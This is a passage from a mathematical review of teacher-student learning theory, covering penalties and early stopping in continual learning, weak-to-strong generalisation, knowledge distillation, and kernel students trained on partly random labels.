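which is of order ln T/(NT). The logarithm is the same as in the best penalty, so the two results match exactly when Nγ = 1/λ. Nγ is the training time on each task, so this is the rule λ = 1/t that matched the two methods only roughly on a single task.

Ridge and gradient descent match more closely here because the student moves only slightly on each task. In the example with 100 tasks, Nγ is 0.0226. In a direction of strength 1, ridge moves the student 2.21 per cent of the way to the new least-squares value and gradient descent moves it 2.24 per cent. Even in the strongest direction, with strength 5.2, the figures are 10.6 and 11.2 per cent.

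Karpel and Soudry state that the two losses differ by an amount of order 1/T. That alone would not be very informative, since either method could still reduce the loss by only an amount of order ln T/T. Their proof gives a slightly better bound, which shrinks faster than 1/T, so the difference becomes negligible.

The best total training time over all tasks, NγT, is half the logarithm in the formula. In the example it is 2.3 for 100 tasks and 3.4 for 1,000. It grows only about one and a half times when the number of tasks grows tenfold, so the best time per task falls. With N = 20, the best step size is 0.0011 for 100 tasks and 0.00017 for 1,000.

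Karpel and Soudry's theorem also covers the case of more examples than weights, whereas the earlier paper assumed α ≤ 1. It applies to the loss on a single large data set as well as to the average loss over many.

### What happens in the special cases

The table gives the loss in the example for four fixed penalties. A student that learned nothing would have a loss of 2, and one that knew the mean teacher exactly would have an expected loss of 1. The penalties 6.6, 44 and 293 are roughly the best for 10, 100 and 1,000 tasks.

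| Tasks | No penalty | λ = 6.6 | λ = 44 | λ = 293 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.300 | 1.207 | 1.631 | 1.928 |
| 100 | 4.480 | 1.236 | 1.043 | 1.507 |
| 1,000 | 4.498 | 1.254 | 1.045 | 1.007 |
| Unlimited | 4.500 | 1.256 | 1.047 | 1.007 |

Without a penalty, the student fits every label of the current task exactly, including the noise, and forgets much of what it knew. Label noise alone contributes σ²/(1 − α), or 2.5, to the error, however many tasks follow. This noise floor is the main reason to use a penalty. Karpel and colleagues derive it as a special case of their formula, and it agrees with an earlier analysis of unpenalised continual regression by Lin and colleagues.

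When teachers vary, more tasks eventually increase the loss for any fixed penalty λ. With λ = 6.6, the loss is lowest after about 17 tasks, at 1.17, and then climbs towards 1.26. It rises because the student's memory of its most recent teachers counts for less in an average over more tasks, not because the student drifts away from the mean teacher. The rise therefore has a finite limit, and it is small in this example. If there is only one teacher and λ is tuned for each T, more tasks always help.

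If w0 = 0 and w̄ = 0, the student starts at the mean teacher and already has everything the tasks share, so Karpel and colleagues note that the best penalty is infinite. This is exactly right for future tasks, where any movement away from the mean adds error, but not quite right for the average over tasks already seen. With T = 1, for instance, the problem is ordinary ridge regression, which has a finite best penalty. In the example with w̄ = 0, the best penalty after 100 tasks is about 380, but it lowers the loss by only 0.2 per cent compared with no learning.

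With no label noise and no teacher variance, all the tasks have the same teacher and exact labels, so limiting the fit to any task has no benefit and the best penalty tends to zero. Each task then removes a share α of the remaining squared distance to the teacher. With α = 0.6, only 0.01 per cent of the initial squared distance is left after ten tasks. For gradient descent, it is best to train to convergence on each task, with any stable step size.

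As λ increases, the loss after infinitely many tasks always falls, and the student's distance to the mean teacher w̄ goes to zero.

### Tests on random data, digits and small networks

Karpel and colleagues first tested the theory on random data with 50 weights, 30 examples per task, and the same noise and teacher variance as in the example. Students with weak penalties improved quickly and then levelled off at a noise floor, while those with very strong penalties barely learned. The best penalty grew almost in proportion to the number of tasks. The predicted late rise in loss did not show up clearly, which is unsurprising because the rise was small and the results were averaged over only five runs.

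Karpel and Soudry ran a similar test with 80 weights, 50 examples and 20 gradient steps per task. Early stopping and the penalty had practically the same loss when both were tuned, and the best step size fell as predicted.

Both papers then used MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, and trained students to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Karpel and colleagues took 500 training images and flipped each label with probability 0.2. Some experiments had a single teacher, and others had a new one for each task, made by adding random noise to the weights of a common teacher. They trained a linear model and a two-layer network with 500 hidden ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. The best penalty grew roughly as T/ln T for both models in both settings. The experiment broke the assumption of uncorrelated inputs, and also that of new inputs, because every task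 used the same images with new labels.

Karpel and Soudry found the corresponding ln T/T pattern for the step size, again with linear models and two-layer ReLU networks, this time with 200 hidden units and ten steps per task. They fitted the constant in front of ln T/T to the results, so these experiments test how the best step size changes with T, but not its absolute size.

In a further test on MNIST with linear students, the size of the best penalty differed from the prediction by a roughly constant factor. Karpel and colleagues traced most of the error to correlations between pixels. When they whitened the images, transforming the inputs to be uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best penalty matched the prediction almost perfectly. They did not repeat this test with the ReLU network, so the evidence for networks concerns only how the best penalty grows with T.

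The growth rule is still useful because it lets someone tune λ on a few tasks and extrapolate. Karpel and colleagues suggest scaling the penalty in proportion to T and ignoring the logarithm, since other unknown factors may matter more. Karpel and Soudry include the logarithm when they extrapolate the step size. Including it works better in the example. Multiplying the best penalty for 10 tasks by 100 gives a penalty of 660 for 1,000 tasks and a loss of 1.05. Including the logarithm gives a penalty of about 220 and a loss of 1.008, close to the best possible 1.007.

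The rule may also not appear when the two methods are combined. Karpel and Soudry ran a limited number of gradient steps on the penalised loss and searched for the best λ. Even with many steps per task, the best λ grew near-linearly only after many tasks. This is probably because limited training already constrains the student about as much as a penalty of 1/(Nγ) would, so an explicit penalty adds little until the number of tasks calls for a stronger one.

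### Penalties that differ between weights

Many methods for continual learning penalise some weights more than others. Elastic weight consolidation, for example, sets the penalties using the Fisher information, which measures how strongly each weight affects the model's predictions on earlier tasks. Experimental studies that both papers cite found that equal penalties on all weights work about as well. Karpel and Soudry asked when this should be true, and derived the exact loss for a single teacher and any fixed set of per-weight penalties.

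Equal penalties can fail badly when the teacher is sparse relative to the starting point, so that only a few weights need to change. With one noiseless task and fewer examples than weights, equal penalties leave at least a share 1 − α of the squared distance, as before. If the penalty is instead tiny on the weights that need to change and large on the others, the student fits the labels with those few weights. With enough examples to determine them, its error can be made arbitrarily small, so the ratio between the two errors has no upper limit.

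The theorem shows what the right penalties could achieve, but choosing them requires knowing which weights matter. The absolute-value penalty discussed earlier for sparse teachers doesn't require this. Karpel and Soudry also prove that, with a single teacher, equal penalties are the best choice only if every weight has to move the same distance from its starting value.

Applying the approximation for long sequences to each weight separately gives a rough idea of the possible gain. The formula for the best penalty is the same, except that the logarithm contains the size of the change that weight needs. Weights that need no change get an infinite penalty and pick up no noise. If the mean teacher in the example were concentrated on a tenth of the weights, the best per-weight penalties would reduce the squared distance from the mean after 100 tasks from about 0.06 to under 0.01.

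Karpel and Soudry tested the idea on MNIST images with 100 examples per task and artificial linear teachers. For a teacher with 100 weights equal to one and the rest zero, the best per-weight penalties did much better than the best equal penalty. For a teacher with all its weights equal to one, equal penalties were best.

One could also penalise combinations of weights, using a full d × d table of penalties. In linear regression without noise, such a table can prevent forgetting entirely, because it can store all the directions that earlier tasks have covered. But it needs far more memory than the model itself, which defeats much of the purpose.

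### Teachers that come back

Independent draws around a mean are a simple picture of change. Karpel and Soudry contrast them with teachers that follow a cycle,

w*ᵢ = A + sin(2πfi)·B,

where A and B are fixed lists of weights and f is the frequency. An average over all past teachers would say little about how well the student handles the current point in the cycle. They therefore compared the student only with teachers at the same point in the cycle as the latest task, and took the worst point after infinitely many tasks.

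They derived this loss exactly, then searched numerically for the best step size with five steps per task and various values of f and α. The best step size did not shrink to zero as the number of tasks grew, because with ever smaller steps the student would settle at A and fail to follow the teacher's cycle. The best step size balances the gain from following the teacher against the extra noise.

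Part of the difference may come from the measure of loss. Even with independent teachers, the best penalty can stay finite if only the latest task counts, because learning the latest teacher may be worth the extra noise. With 0.6 examples per weight, this happens if the label noise variance is less than 0.8 times the teacher variance. In the running example the two variances are equal, and the loss on the latest task after a long sequence keeps falling as λ grows. Whether the penalty should grow with the number of tasks therefore depends partly on the noise and partly on whether the student must do well on all the tasks or mainly on the latest one.

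### Worst cases and classification

Levinstein and colleagues studied the same kind of penalty in 2025 and found a very different rule for setting it. They assumed one noiseless teacher, arbitrary fixed inputs and tasks in random order, and sought a worst-case guarantee on the training error. A fixed penalty of order ln T gives a nearly optimal guarantee. From T = 100 to T = 1,000 tasks, ln T grows by a factor of 1.5, while the best penalty in the example grows by a factor of 6.6.

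The two rules apply to different problems. Karpel and colleagues calculate the average error on new data for random inputs, and their best penalty is zero without noise or differences between teachers. Those two factors make the best penalty grow with T, and Levinstein and colleagues include neither. They also do not rule out that another fixed penalty might do better. When the steps are small, their early-stopping rule uses a total step size Nγ of order 1/ln T, so the match Nγ = 1/λ holds in their setting too.

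Levinstein and colleagues get the best possible worst-case rate with a penalty that increases from task to task. An increasing penalty should also help in the average case. If λ grew in proportion to the number of tasks seen so far, all the tasks would have about equal weight in the student's estimate, which would remove most of the disadvantage of not storing the data.

*Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2023) studies linear students that sort examples into two classes, on tasks that a single set of weights could classify without error. With a very weak penalty, the student's weights point in the same direction as if each task had moved them the shortest distance to weights that classify all of that task's examples correctly with a fixed margin. Each task brings the student closer to the set of weights that would solve all the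 tasks, or at least no further away. But in some sequences it remains far from that set however many tasks it sees, though it does converge if the same tasks keep returning in a cycle or at random.

Two results from regression do not carry over to a sequence of classification tasks. Penalties weighted by Fisher information do not necessarily prevent forgetting, and early stopping does not lead to the same solutions as a weak penalty, although it does for a single classification task. Evron and colleagues also found that changing the penalty's strength from task to task can prevent the student from reaching a solution that works for all tasks, so the advice to increase the strength gradually may apply only to regression.

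## Learning from labels made by an imperfect trained model

So far, the teacher has been the rule that generates the labels. Machine-learning researchers also use the word for a trained model whose outputs serve as labels for another model, and this section does the same. The true rule is the one this teacher was trained to learn. The student trains only on the teacher's labels, including the mistakes, but its test error still measures its distance from the true rule.

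A trained teacher makes the same mistake every time it gets the same input, so its mistakes do not average out over fresh examples as label noise does. These mistakes form a pattern that a student will learn if it trains for long enough. Overtraining is therefore possible even with an unlimited supply of fresh inputs.

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small language model, GPT-2, on correct labels for a task, then used its outputs to train the much larger GPT-4. In some settings, GPT-4 outperformed GPT-2 on the task. They called this weak-to-strong generalisation and proposed the setup as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves.

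### How early stopping removes a small teacher's errors

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* that the effect can occur without language models or pretraining. Their teacher and student are both two-layer random-feature networks. The first layer's weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only how the second layer combines the first layer's outputs. Training such a network is therefore linear regression on random functions of the input.

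The teacher has few units and the student has many more (infinitely many in most of the analysis). The teacher trains on unlimited correctly labelled data, so all of its error comes from having too few units. The student starts from zero and follows gradient flow on unlimited new inputs labelled by the teacher. If the teacher has coefficient c along a direction of strength s, the student's coefficient at time t is

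[1 − exp(−ts)]·c.

This is the same early-stopping filter, with the teacher's coefficient in place of the least-squares value. With unlimited training, the student becomes an exact copy of the teacher.

Suppose the units are linear and the inputs have one strong direction of variance 1 and 1,000 weak directions of variance 0.01. The true rule depends only on the strong direction, and errors are scaled so that always predicting zero has an error of 1. Each of the teacher's random units responds to all 1,001 directions, so a teacher that uses the strong direction also depends somewhat on the weak ones. With about 80 units, the lowest error it can reach is about 0.1.

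Since this compromise is optimal, rescaling the teacher's output can't reduce its error, and this determines how the error splits between the strong and weak directions. The teacher's coefficient along the strong direction is 0.9 instead of 1, which contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to the error. The remaining 0.09 comes from the weak directions, where the true rule is zero.

At t = 7 the student has learned 99.9 per cent of the teacher's coefficient along the strong direction but only 7 per cent of the teacher's coefficients along the weak ones. The student's error is then 0.011, about a tenth of the teacher's. By t = 100 the error has risen to 0.046, and with unlimited training it reaches the teacher's 0.1.

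If the teacher's error is L, the student's error can come close to L². Medvedev and colleagues prove this for linear units, up to logarithmic factors, when the true rule lies in a few strong directions and the number of weak directions grows suitably with the teacher's size. In simulations with teachers of up to 4,096 units, the student's error was proportional to L^2.03.

They also study ReLU units, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere. If the inputs have more than 200 dimensions, the student's error is at most of order L^1.49, again up to logarithms. This exponent assumes Gaussian universality, meaning that the error would be the same if the network's features were Gaussian with the same covariances. Even without this assumption, the ratio of the student's error to the teacher's tends to zero as the teacher grows. Simulations with 32-dimensional inputs, 16,384 student units and 16 to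 256 teacher units gave an exponent of 1.85, so the bound is probably loose.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) contains a similar result for classification, with a non-linear student that learns its own features. With abundant data, training can be stopped at a point where the student predicts the true label on every training example, including those the teacher mislabelled.

### A limit that the student cannot pass

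Medvedev and colleagues also proved that the student can't do much better than L²:

student error ≥ ¼·[√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L)]² ≥ ¾·L².

The bound requires that neither model could fit its own training target better by scaling its predictions down towards zero. Least squares meets this condition. So does gradient flow started from zero, whenever it is stopped, and so does fitting with any convex penalty that is smallest at zero. The bound holds for any features, even if pretraining has given the student much better ones than the teacher has.

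The proof is geometric, with the true rule, the teacher and the student as points in a space of functions. The condition places the teacher inside a ball whose diameter runs from zero to the true rule, and the student inside a second ball whose diameter runs from zero to the teacher. The bound is the squared distance from the true rule to the nearest point of the second ball.

For a teacher with error 0.1, the student's error is at least 0.0092, so the student in the example is already close to this minimum. For a teacher with error 0.9, barely better than predicting zero, the student's error is at least 0.65. Even in a long chain of students, each learning from the one before, every student's error is at least L²/4.

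The limit need not hold for a student that starts from pretrained weights close to the true rule, or whose penalty pulls it towards such weights. These weights already contain part of the rule, whereas good features only make some directions easier to learn. The limit also fails if the teacher's outputs are too large, as happens when the teacher has overfitted noisy labels.

### When one stopping time cannot serve the whole target

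*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) calculates the student's error in the same model at any stopping time. With ReLU units and inputs on a sphere in d dimensions, the directions are functions called spherical harmonics, which are grouped by degree (1 for linear, 2 for quadratic, and so on). There are about d^k functions of degree k, and the student needs a training time of about d^(k+1) to learn them. The teacher can learn them only if it has many more than d^k units.

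Consider a true rule of a single degree k on d inputs, and a teacher with m units. When m is well above d^k, the teacher's error is of order d^k/m and the best student's error is of order (d^k/m)². The general bound of Medvedev and colleagues guarantees that the student improves on the teacher only when m is above d^(2k). For a quadratic rule with 100 inputs, these two thresholds are roughly 10,000 and 100 million units.

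The student's error has two parts: a bias, which falls during training, and a variance, which grows as the student copies errors that depend on the teacher's particular random units. The best stopping time balances the two, but stopping somewhat earlier or later can give an error of similar order. For a quadratic rule and a teacher with d⁷ units, the teacher's error is of order d⁻⁵. Stopping once the student has learned either degree 2 or degree 4 gives an error of order d⁻¹⁰, up to logarithms. If the student also learns degree 6, its error rises to order d⁻⁷.

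When the true rule has several parts, there may be no stopping time at which the student has learned them all without copying too many of the teacher's mistakes. Oliveira and Paquette study a rule with a large quadratic part and a degree-4 part that makes up a fraction of order d⁻⁵ of the rule's total squared size. The teacher has d⁵ units, enough to learn both parts, and its error is of order d⁻³. If the rule had only one of these parts, the student could reach the square of the teacher's error. With both, a student that stops before learning degree 4 misses the small part, which leaves an error of order d⁻⁵. If it trains long enough to learn degree 4, it also copies the mistakes that the teacher made in degree 4 while fitting the quadratic part, which add an error of about the same size.

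The student's error is therefore of order d⁻⁵, or L^(5/3), at the best stopping time. With 100 inputs, and ignoring constant factors, the teacher's error would be 10⁻⁶ and the student's 10⁻¹⁰. The student's error would then be a hundred times the square of the teacher's, which is 10⁻¹².

The student gains far less if the teacher has too few units for one part of the rule. If the teacher has d³ units and the rule's degree-4 part has a share of order 1/d, the teacher learns the quadratic part and almost none of the degree-4 part. Teacher and student errors are both of order 1/d, so the student gains at most a constant factor. Early stopping can remove what the teacher added by mistake, but it can't restore what the teacher never learned. If the teacher has enough units for every part, the student's error is always smaller than the teacher's by some power of d, provided the student stops after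 learning the highest degree in the rule and before reaching the limit of the teacher's capacity.

These results rely on the Gaussian assumption throughout and on an infinitely wide student. Simulations with up to 28 inputs matched the formulas closely.

### A student that makes up for a missing penalty

The teachers above had perfect data. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies a teacher trained on a limited number of noisy examples. The teacher and student are both linear, and the inputs have equal variance in every direction. Both are trained with a ridge penalty instead of early stopping, and the two methods have similar effects on linear students. The teacher fits its examples with penalty λ_t. The student then fits the teacher's labels on new inputs with penalty λ_s.

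If λ_t is at least the best penalty λ* = σ²/(αr²), the student never outperforms the teacher, whatever its own penalty. If λ_t is below λ*, the student can outperform it. In the simplest case, where the student has unlimited inputs, its weights are the teacher's divided by 1 + λ_s. A teacher with too weak a penalty has fitted noise, which makes its weights too large, so shrinking them helps. At λ* they are already the right size, and above λ* they are too small.

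With r² = 1 and σ² = 0.2, as in the earlier examples, a teacher with no penalty has an excess risk of 1.00 at 1.2 examples per weight. A student with λ_s = 1 halves all the teacher's weights and has an excess risk of 0.50. At two examples per weight, the best student penalty is 0.2, which lowers the excess risk from 0.20 to 0.17. Tuned ridge on the original examples would have given 0.29 in the first case and 0.15 in the second. The student does worse because it shrinks every direction equally, while tuned ridge shrinks the unreliable ones most.

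A student trained on a limited number of inputs also loses some of what the teacher learned. If the student has more inputs than weights, any sufficiently small penalty lets it beat an under-regularised teacher. If it has fewer, it beats the teacher only if its own penalty lies within a certain range and the teacher's penalty is far enough below λ*. Moniri and Hassani print the condition on the teacher's penalty with the inequality reversed, but the direction stated here follows from their formula for the error.

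The second mechanism lets the student outperform even a perfectly tuned teacher. The student's penalty is almost zero along one direction and equally strong along all others. Pretraining on related tasks might supply such a direction. The gain is proportional to the square of the direction's correlation with the true rule.

With four examples per weight and σ² = 1, the tuned teacher's excess risk is 0.24. A student with unlimited inputs and the best penalty strength has an excess risk of 0.22 when the correlation is 0.68, 0.17 when it is 0.89 and 0.06 when the favoured direction is exactly right. The last figure is the square of the teacher's excess risk, as in the random-feature example. In simulations where the student also had four inputs per weight, it beat the teacher when the favoured direction was strongly correlated, but not when it was weakly correlated.

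An aligned penalty can help much more if the teacher is badly tuned. The unpenalised teacher at 1.2 examples per weight is no better than predicting zero, but its errors are spread over all directions. With many weights, a student that keeps only the correct direction therefore has almost no excess risk. This doesn't contradict the ¾L² limit, because scaling down this teacher's predictions would bring them closer to the true rule.

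In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same divide in random-feature networks trained on noisy data. The student's error can't fall at a faster rate than an optimally tuned teacher's as the data grow, but a student with a suitable size and penalty always achieves a faster rate when the teacher's error comes mainly from fitting noise. In some cases, the student reaches the best rate possible for any method even though the teacher's error doesn't shrink.

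Simple shrinkage can't help when the teacher's penalty was too strong, but combining the two models can. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, weight the student's predictions by ξ and the teacher's by 1 − ξ. With equal-variance inputs and the best ξ, the mixture beats the teacher at every λ_t except λ*, for any positive student penalty. When the teacher's penalty is too strong, the best ξ is negative, which makes the mixture's predictions larger than the teacher's. A small set of correctly labelled examples is enough to estimate the best ξ, but unlabelled inputs alone are not.

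Moniri and Hassani's last case involves networks that learn features. The true rule has an easy part specific to the task and a hard part that many tasks share. The teacher learns only the easy part, but the student has already learned the hard part in pretraining. After a single gradient step on the teacher's labels, the student's features align with both parts. Longer training could make the student forget the hard part, so stopping early matters here too.

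### Inheriting the teacher's penalty

Before researchers became interested in weak teachers, they mostly studied the reverse, knowledge distillation, in which a large model's outputs train a smaller one. Saglietti and Zdeborová (2020), in *Solvable Model for Inheriting the Regularization through Knowledge Distillation*, asked whether the benefit of a penalty passes from teacher to student. The task in their model is to tell which of two overlapping Gaussian clouds a point comes from, when one cloud has 20 per cent of the points. The teacher is a linear classifier with a ridge penalty. The student can use only half of the weights, has no penalty, and learns the probabilities that the teacher assigns to the original training points.

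The benefit of the teacher's penalty carries over to the student. A student trained on yes-or-no labels without a penalty tends to end up with weights that are too large, and training on the teacher's more moderate probabilities prevents this. With plenty of data, the teacher penalty that produced the best teacher also produced the best student. The person training the student doesn't need to know what penalty the teacher used.

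However, distillation did no better than a tuned penalty on the student itself. Test error was nearly the same for both methods at 4.5 examples per input dimension, and lower with the direct penalty at 1.5. Adding a penalty to the distilled student, or mixing the teacher's probabilities with the true labels, at best matched the direct penalty.

The result changed when the teacher was better than any ridge-penalised classifier. For two clouds of unequal size, logistic regression with the best ridge penalty falls clearly short of the lowest possible error, but averaging the training points, each multiplied by the sign of its label, and choosing the right threshold achieves it. A student that learned from a teacher this good came close to the lowest error possible with half of the weights, especially when data were plentiful.

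Saglietti and Zdeborová used the replica method from statistical physics, which is not fully rigorous, but their calculations matched simulations with 4,000 input dimensions.

*Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) describes a 2025 result by Ildiz and colleagues for unpenalised linear students. When there are fewer examples than weights, a well-chosen teacher that differs from the true rule gives the student a lower error than correct labels would. No teacher is better than the true rule when examples outnumber weights.

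## Classification when a share of the labels is random

Most of the teachers so far have produced numerical labels, but in classification the label is a category, so a linear teacher's label shows only which side of a boundary an input lies on. *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) calculates how well a student can do when the teacher's label is only a sign and is always correct.

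### A teacher that outputs only a sign

The inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. The teacher labels each input x as +1 or −1, the sign of x·w*, where w* is its weight vector. The student has its own weight vector w and predicts the sign of x·w. It is wrong on inputs that fall between its boundary and the teacher's, so its test error is the angle between w and w* divided by π, regardless of the vectors' lengths.

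Aubin and colleagues compared three training losses, each with a ridge penalty towards zero. If z is the student's output before the sign is taken, the square loss is ½(y − z)², the logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−yz)) and the hinge loss is the larger of 0 and 1 − yz. Physicists had used non-rigorous methods to obtain formulas for the test error when n and d are both large, and Aubin and colleagues proved them. Simulations with 1,000 weights closely matched the formulas. They also compared the test errors with the lowest error that any method can reach.

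Logistic regression with the best penalty came within about 0.00001 of this benchmark, and the hinge loss did almost as well. Omitting the penalty raises the error only slightly, because a linear boundary can always separate these labels. Paik and colleagues recall that gradient descent on the logistic loss then converges to the direction with the largest margin, which keeps the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example. With many examples per weight, the error of this solution is 0.500/α and the lowest possible error is 0.4417/α, so a penalty can remove at most about 12 per cent of the error.

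The error of ridge regression, which uses the square loss, falls only as 0.2405/√α whatever the penalty, where α is the number of examples per weight. At α = 100 the error is 2.4 per cent, compared with 0.44 per cent for the best method. Without a penalty, the error also rises to 50 per cent at α = 1, even though the labels contain no mistakes.

The peak appears because a sign is not a linear function of the input. Let g be the teacher's output before the sign, scaled to have variance 1. The label can be split into

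y = a·g + remainder, with a = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80.

The remainder has variance 1 − a² ≈ 0.36 and is uncorrelated with g, so it acts as label noise for a linear student trained with the square loss. The earlier formula for the best penalty then gives λ* = (π/2 − 1)/α ≈ 0.571/α. Aubin and colleagues do not divide the loss by n, which removes the α. They found numerically that the best penalty was about 0.5708 at every sample ratio, and a calculation confirmed it.

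Logistic regression's success depends on the teacher. Aubin and colleagues found that it performed very poorly when no linear boundary could separate the teacher's two classes.

### Rules and facts

Some of what a model should learn follows no rule. Most English verbs form the past tense by adding "-ed", but a speaker has to memorise that "go" becomes "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) presents a teacher-student model of this mixture. Each training label follows the sign teacher with probability 1 − ε and is set by a coin toss with probability ε. The training data do not mark which labels are random.

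Replacing a share ε of the teacher's labels with coin tosses is equivalent to flipping each label with probability ε/2, because a coin toss agrees with the teacher half the time. With ε = 0.1, 5 per cent of the labels are wrong on average. The model differs from ordinary label noise only in how it measures error. The test error is the share of new inputs on which the student disagrees with the teacher's rule, and the memorisation error is the share of randomly labelled training examples that the student gets wrong.

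A linear student cannot do well on both the test set and the randomly labelled training examples. If it learned the teacher's weights exactly, it would have no test error but would misclassify half of the random labels. With the square loss and no penalty, it can fit every training label only up to one example per weight. With the hinge loss and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 3.8 examples per weight.

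### A student with room to memorise

A kernel student can fit any set of labels. It predicts by comparing a new input with every training input,

f(x) = c₁k(x₁, x) + … + cₙk(xₙ, x),

where k is a fixed measure of similarity, the kernel, and each training example has one adjustable coefficient. Farné and colleagues consider kernels that depend only on the product x·x′/d. One is the Gaussian kernel, exp[−η(1 − x·x′/d)]. Others describe very wide random-feature networks, and each choice of unit gives its own kernel.

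Boncoraglio and Zdeborová followed the training of such a student in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*. They use kernel gradient flow,

dc/dt = y − Kc,

where K is the n × n table of similarities between training inputs. The entries of Kc are the student's current predictions on the training set, so each coefficient changes at a rate equal to the current error on its own example. Without a penalty, training continues until every error is zero, which means that the student interpolates the random labels too.

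In high dimensions a simpler description is available. Two different random inputs are almost perpendicular, so x·x′/d is close to 0, whereas the product of an input with itself is 1. The kernel therefore matters only near 0 and at 1, and apart from a constant that has no effect on the errors,

K ≈ μ₁²·XXᵀ/d + μ⋆²·I,

where μ₁² is the slope of the kernel at 0, and μ⋆² is its value at 1 minus its value and slope at 0.

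The first part works like a linear student. The second raises only the similarity of each training example to itself, so the student can adjust its answer on that example without changing its answers elsewhere. The student's predictions on new inputs therefore depend only on the first part and are linear.

The kernel angle γ measures the balance between the two parts:

tan γ = μ₁/μ⋆.

At 90 degrees the kernel is purely linear and has no extra capacity for memorising. At small angles most of its capacity is used to memorise individual examples. Two kernels with the same angle have the same error curves, apart from a change in the time scale.

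On new inputs the second part acts as a built-in penalty, like the many weak directions discussed earlier. The kernel student's objective contains no penalty, but if its coefficients start at zero, it has the same filter, apart from the time scale, as a linear student trained by gradient flow on a ridge objective with penalty κ = cot²γ/α.

### The threshold angle

For linear students, early stopping helps only if the penalty is weaker than the best one, λ*. The same comparison settles the matter here. Random labels lower the correlation between label and teacher, so a becomes (1 − ε)√(2/π) and λ* = (1 − a²)/(αa²). The built-in penalty κ equals λ* at the angle γc for which

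cot²γc = (1 − a²)/a² = π/[2(1 − ε)²] − 1.

Both penalties are inversely proportional to α, so the threshold depends only on ε, not on the amount of data. With ε = 0.1, the teacher accounts for 0.516 of the label variance, leaving 0.484. Dividing the remainder by the teacher's share gives cot²γc = 0.939, so γc is about 0.255π, or 46 degrees.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová proved three results about the test error of unpenalised training:

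- If γ is above γc, the test error falls, reaches a minimum at a finite time and eventually rises, so early stopping helps.
- If γ is below γc, the test error falls until the student interpolates, so for that kernel it is best to train to the end.
- If γ equals γc, the interpolating student has a lower test error than any other kernel of this type reaches at any stopping time.

As the student learns a direction, its weights become better aligned with the teacher but also pick up variance, some of it from noise. The proof compares these two effects. By the end of training, the variance per unit of alignment is proportional to (s + λ*)/(s + κ). If κ is below λ*, this ratio is highest in the weakest directions, which the student learns last, so the final stage of training does more harm than good. If κ is above λ*, the ratio is lowest in the weakest directions, and late training always helps.

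When κ = λ*, the ratio is the same everywhere and the final filter is s/(s + λ*), the best linear filter for this task. No other angle produces this filter without a penalty. Early stopping cannot produce it either, because the exponential term gives the filter a different shape at every finite time.

More random labels mean more noise and so a stronger best penalty, which requires a smaller angle. The threshold is 53 degrees with no random labels, 40 degrees at ε = 0.2 and 24 degrees at ε = 0.5. For a fixed kernel one can turn the formula round and ask what share of random labels it can absorb before early stopping becomes useful:

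εc = 1 − √(π/2)·sin γ.

For γ = π/5, or 36 degrees, this gives 0.263, so training to interpolation is best for this kernel if less than 26.3 per cent of the labels are random, and stopping early is better if more are.

Some common kernels have angles above the threshold for every ε. The angle is 59 degrees for the kernel of very wide networks of ReLU units, and 73 degrees for units that apply the error function, a smooth step. Early stopping helps both kernels even if all the labels follow the rule. Units that output a sign give an angle of 53 degrees, exactly the threshold for ε = 0.

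### Stopping early against a tuned penalty

Farné and colleagues derived the best explicit penalty for each kernel. In their units it is

λ = μ₁²·(cot²γc − cot²γ)

when γ is above the threshold, and zero otherwise. This is again a subtraction of the built-in penalty from the best total penalty. Every kernel above the threshold therefore reaches the same lowest error once its penalty is tuned. Below the threshold the built-in penalty is already too strong. A negative penalty could cancel the excess, but Farné and colleagues allow only positive ones.

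The table applies the formulas to one of their examples, with ε = 0.1 and 2.22 training examples per input dimension. The last column gives the share of random labels that the student gets wrong when its penalty is tuned for the lowest test error.

| Kernel | Angle | Test error, interpolating | Test error, best stopping time | Test error, best penalty | Random labels wrong, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
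| Error function | 73° | 22.14% | 20.87% | 20.84% | 17% |
| ReLU | 59° | 21.20% | 20.86% | 20.84% | 1.3% |
| Threshold | 46° | 20.84% | 20.84% | 20.84% | 0% |
| γ = π/5 | 36° | 21.07% | 21.07% | 21.07% | 0% |

Early stopping does worse than the tuned penalty for the two kernels above the threshold, but the gap is about 0.02 percentage points, too small to notice in practice. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová find a larger gap when the coefficients start from large random values. The starting values do not change the threshold, because their effect fades faster than the late changes that determine whether the error rises.

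The benefit of stopping at all is also modest. For the kernel with γ = π/5, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová mapped the difference in error between the interpolating student and the best stopping time over a range of sample ratios and shares of random labels, with contours from 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. With half the labels random and two examples per dimension, interpolation gives an error of 33.6 per cent and the tuned penalty 33.4, so stopping cannot gain more than 0.2 points.

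Kernels that are closer to linear benefit more from a penalty, particularly near one example per dimension, where the unpenalised linear student's error peaks. At that point, with ε = 0.1, the error-function kernel has an error of 31.1 per cent when it interpolates and 28.4 per cent with the best penalty. When data are plentiful, the choice of kernel and penalty hardly matters. For ε = 0.1, the error approaches 0.31/√α for every kernel, with any fixed penalty or none.

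The penalty has a drawback that test error does not measure. The tuned error-function kernel fails to memorise a sixth of the random labels, while the threshold kernel reaches the same test error and memorises all of them. This does no harm if the random labels are mistakes, but if they are facts that the student will need later, the angle of the kernel matters even though tuning makes the test errors equal.

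However, choosing the threshold kernel requires knowing ε, the share of labels that are random. If ε is unknown, tuning the penalty on held-out examples gives the same test error with any kernel well above the threshold.

### Other losses and the best possible error

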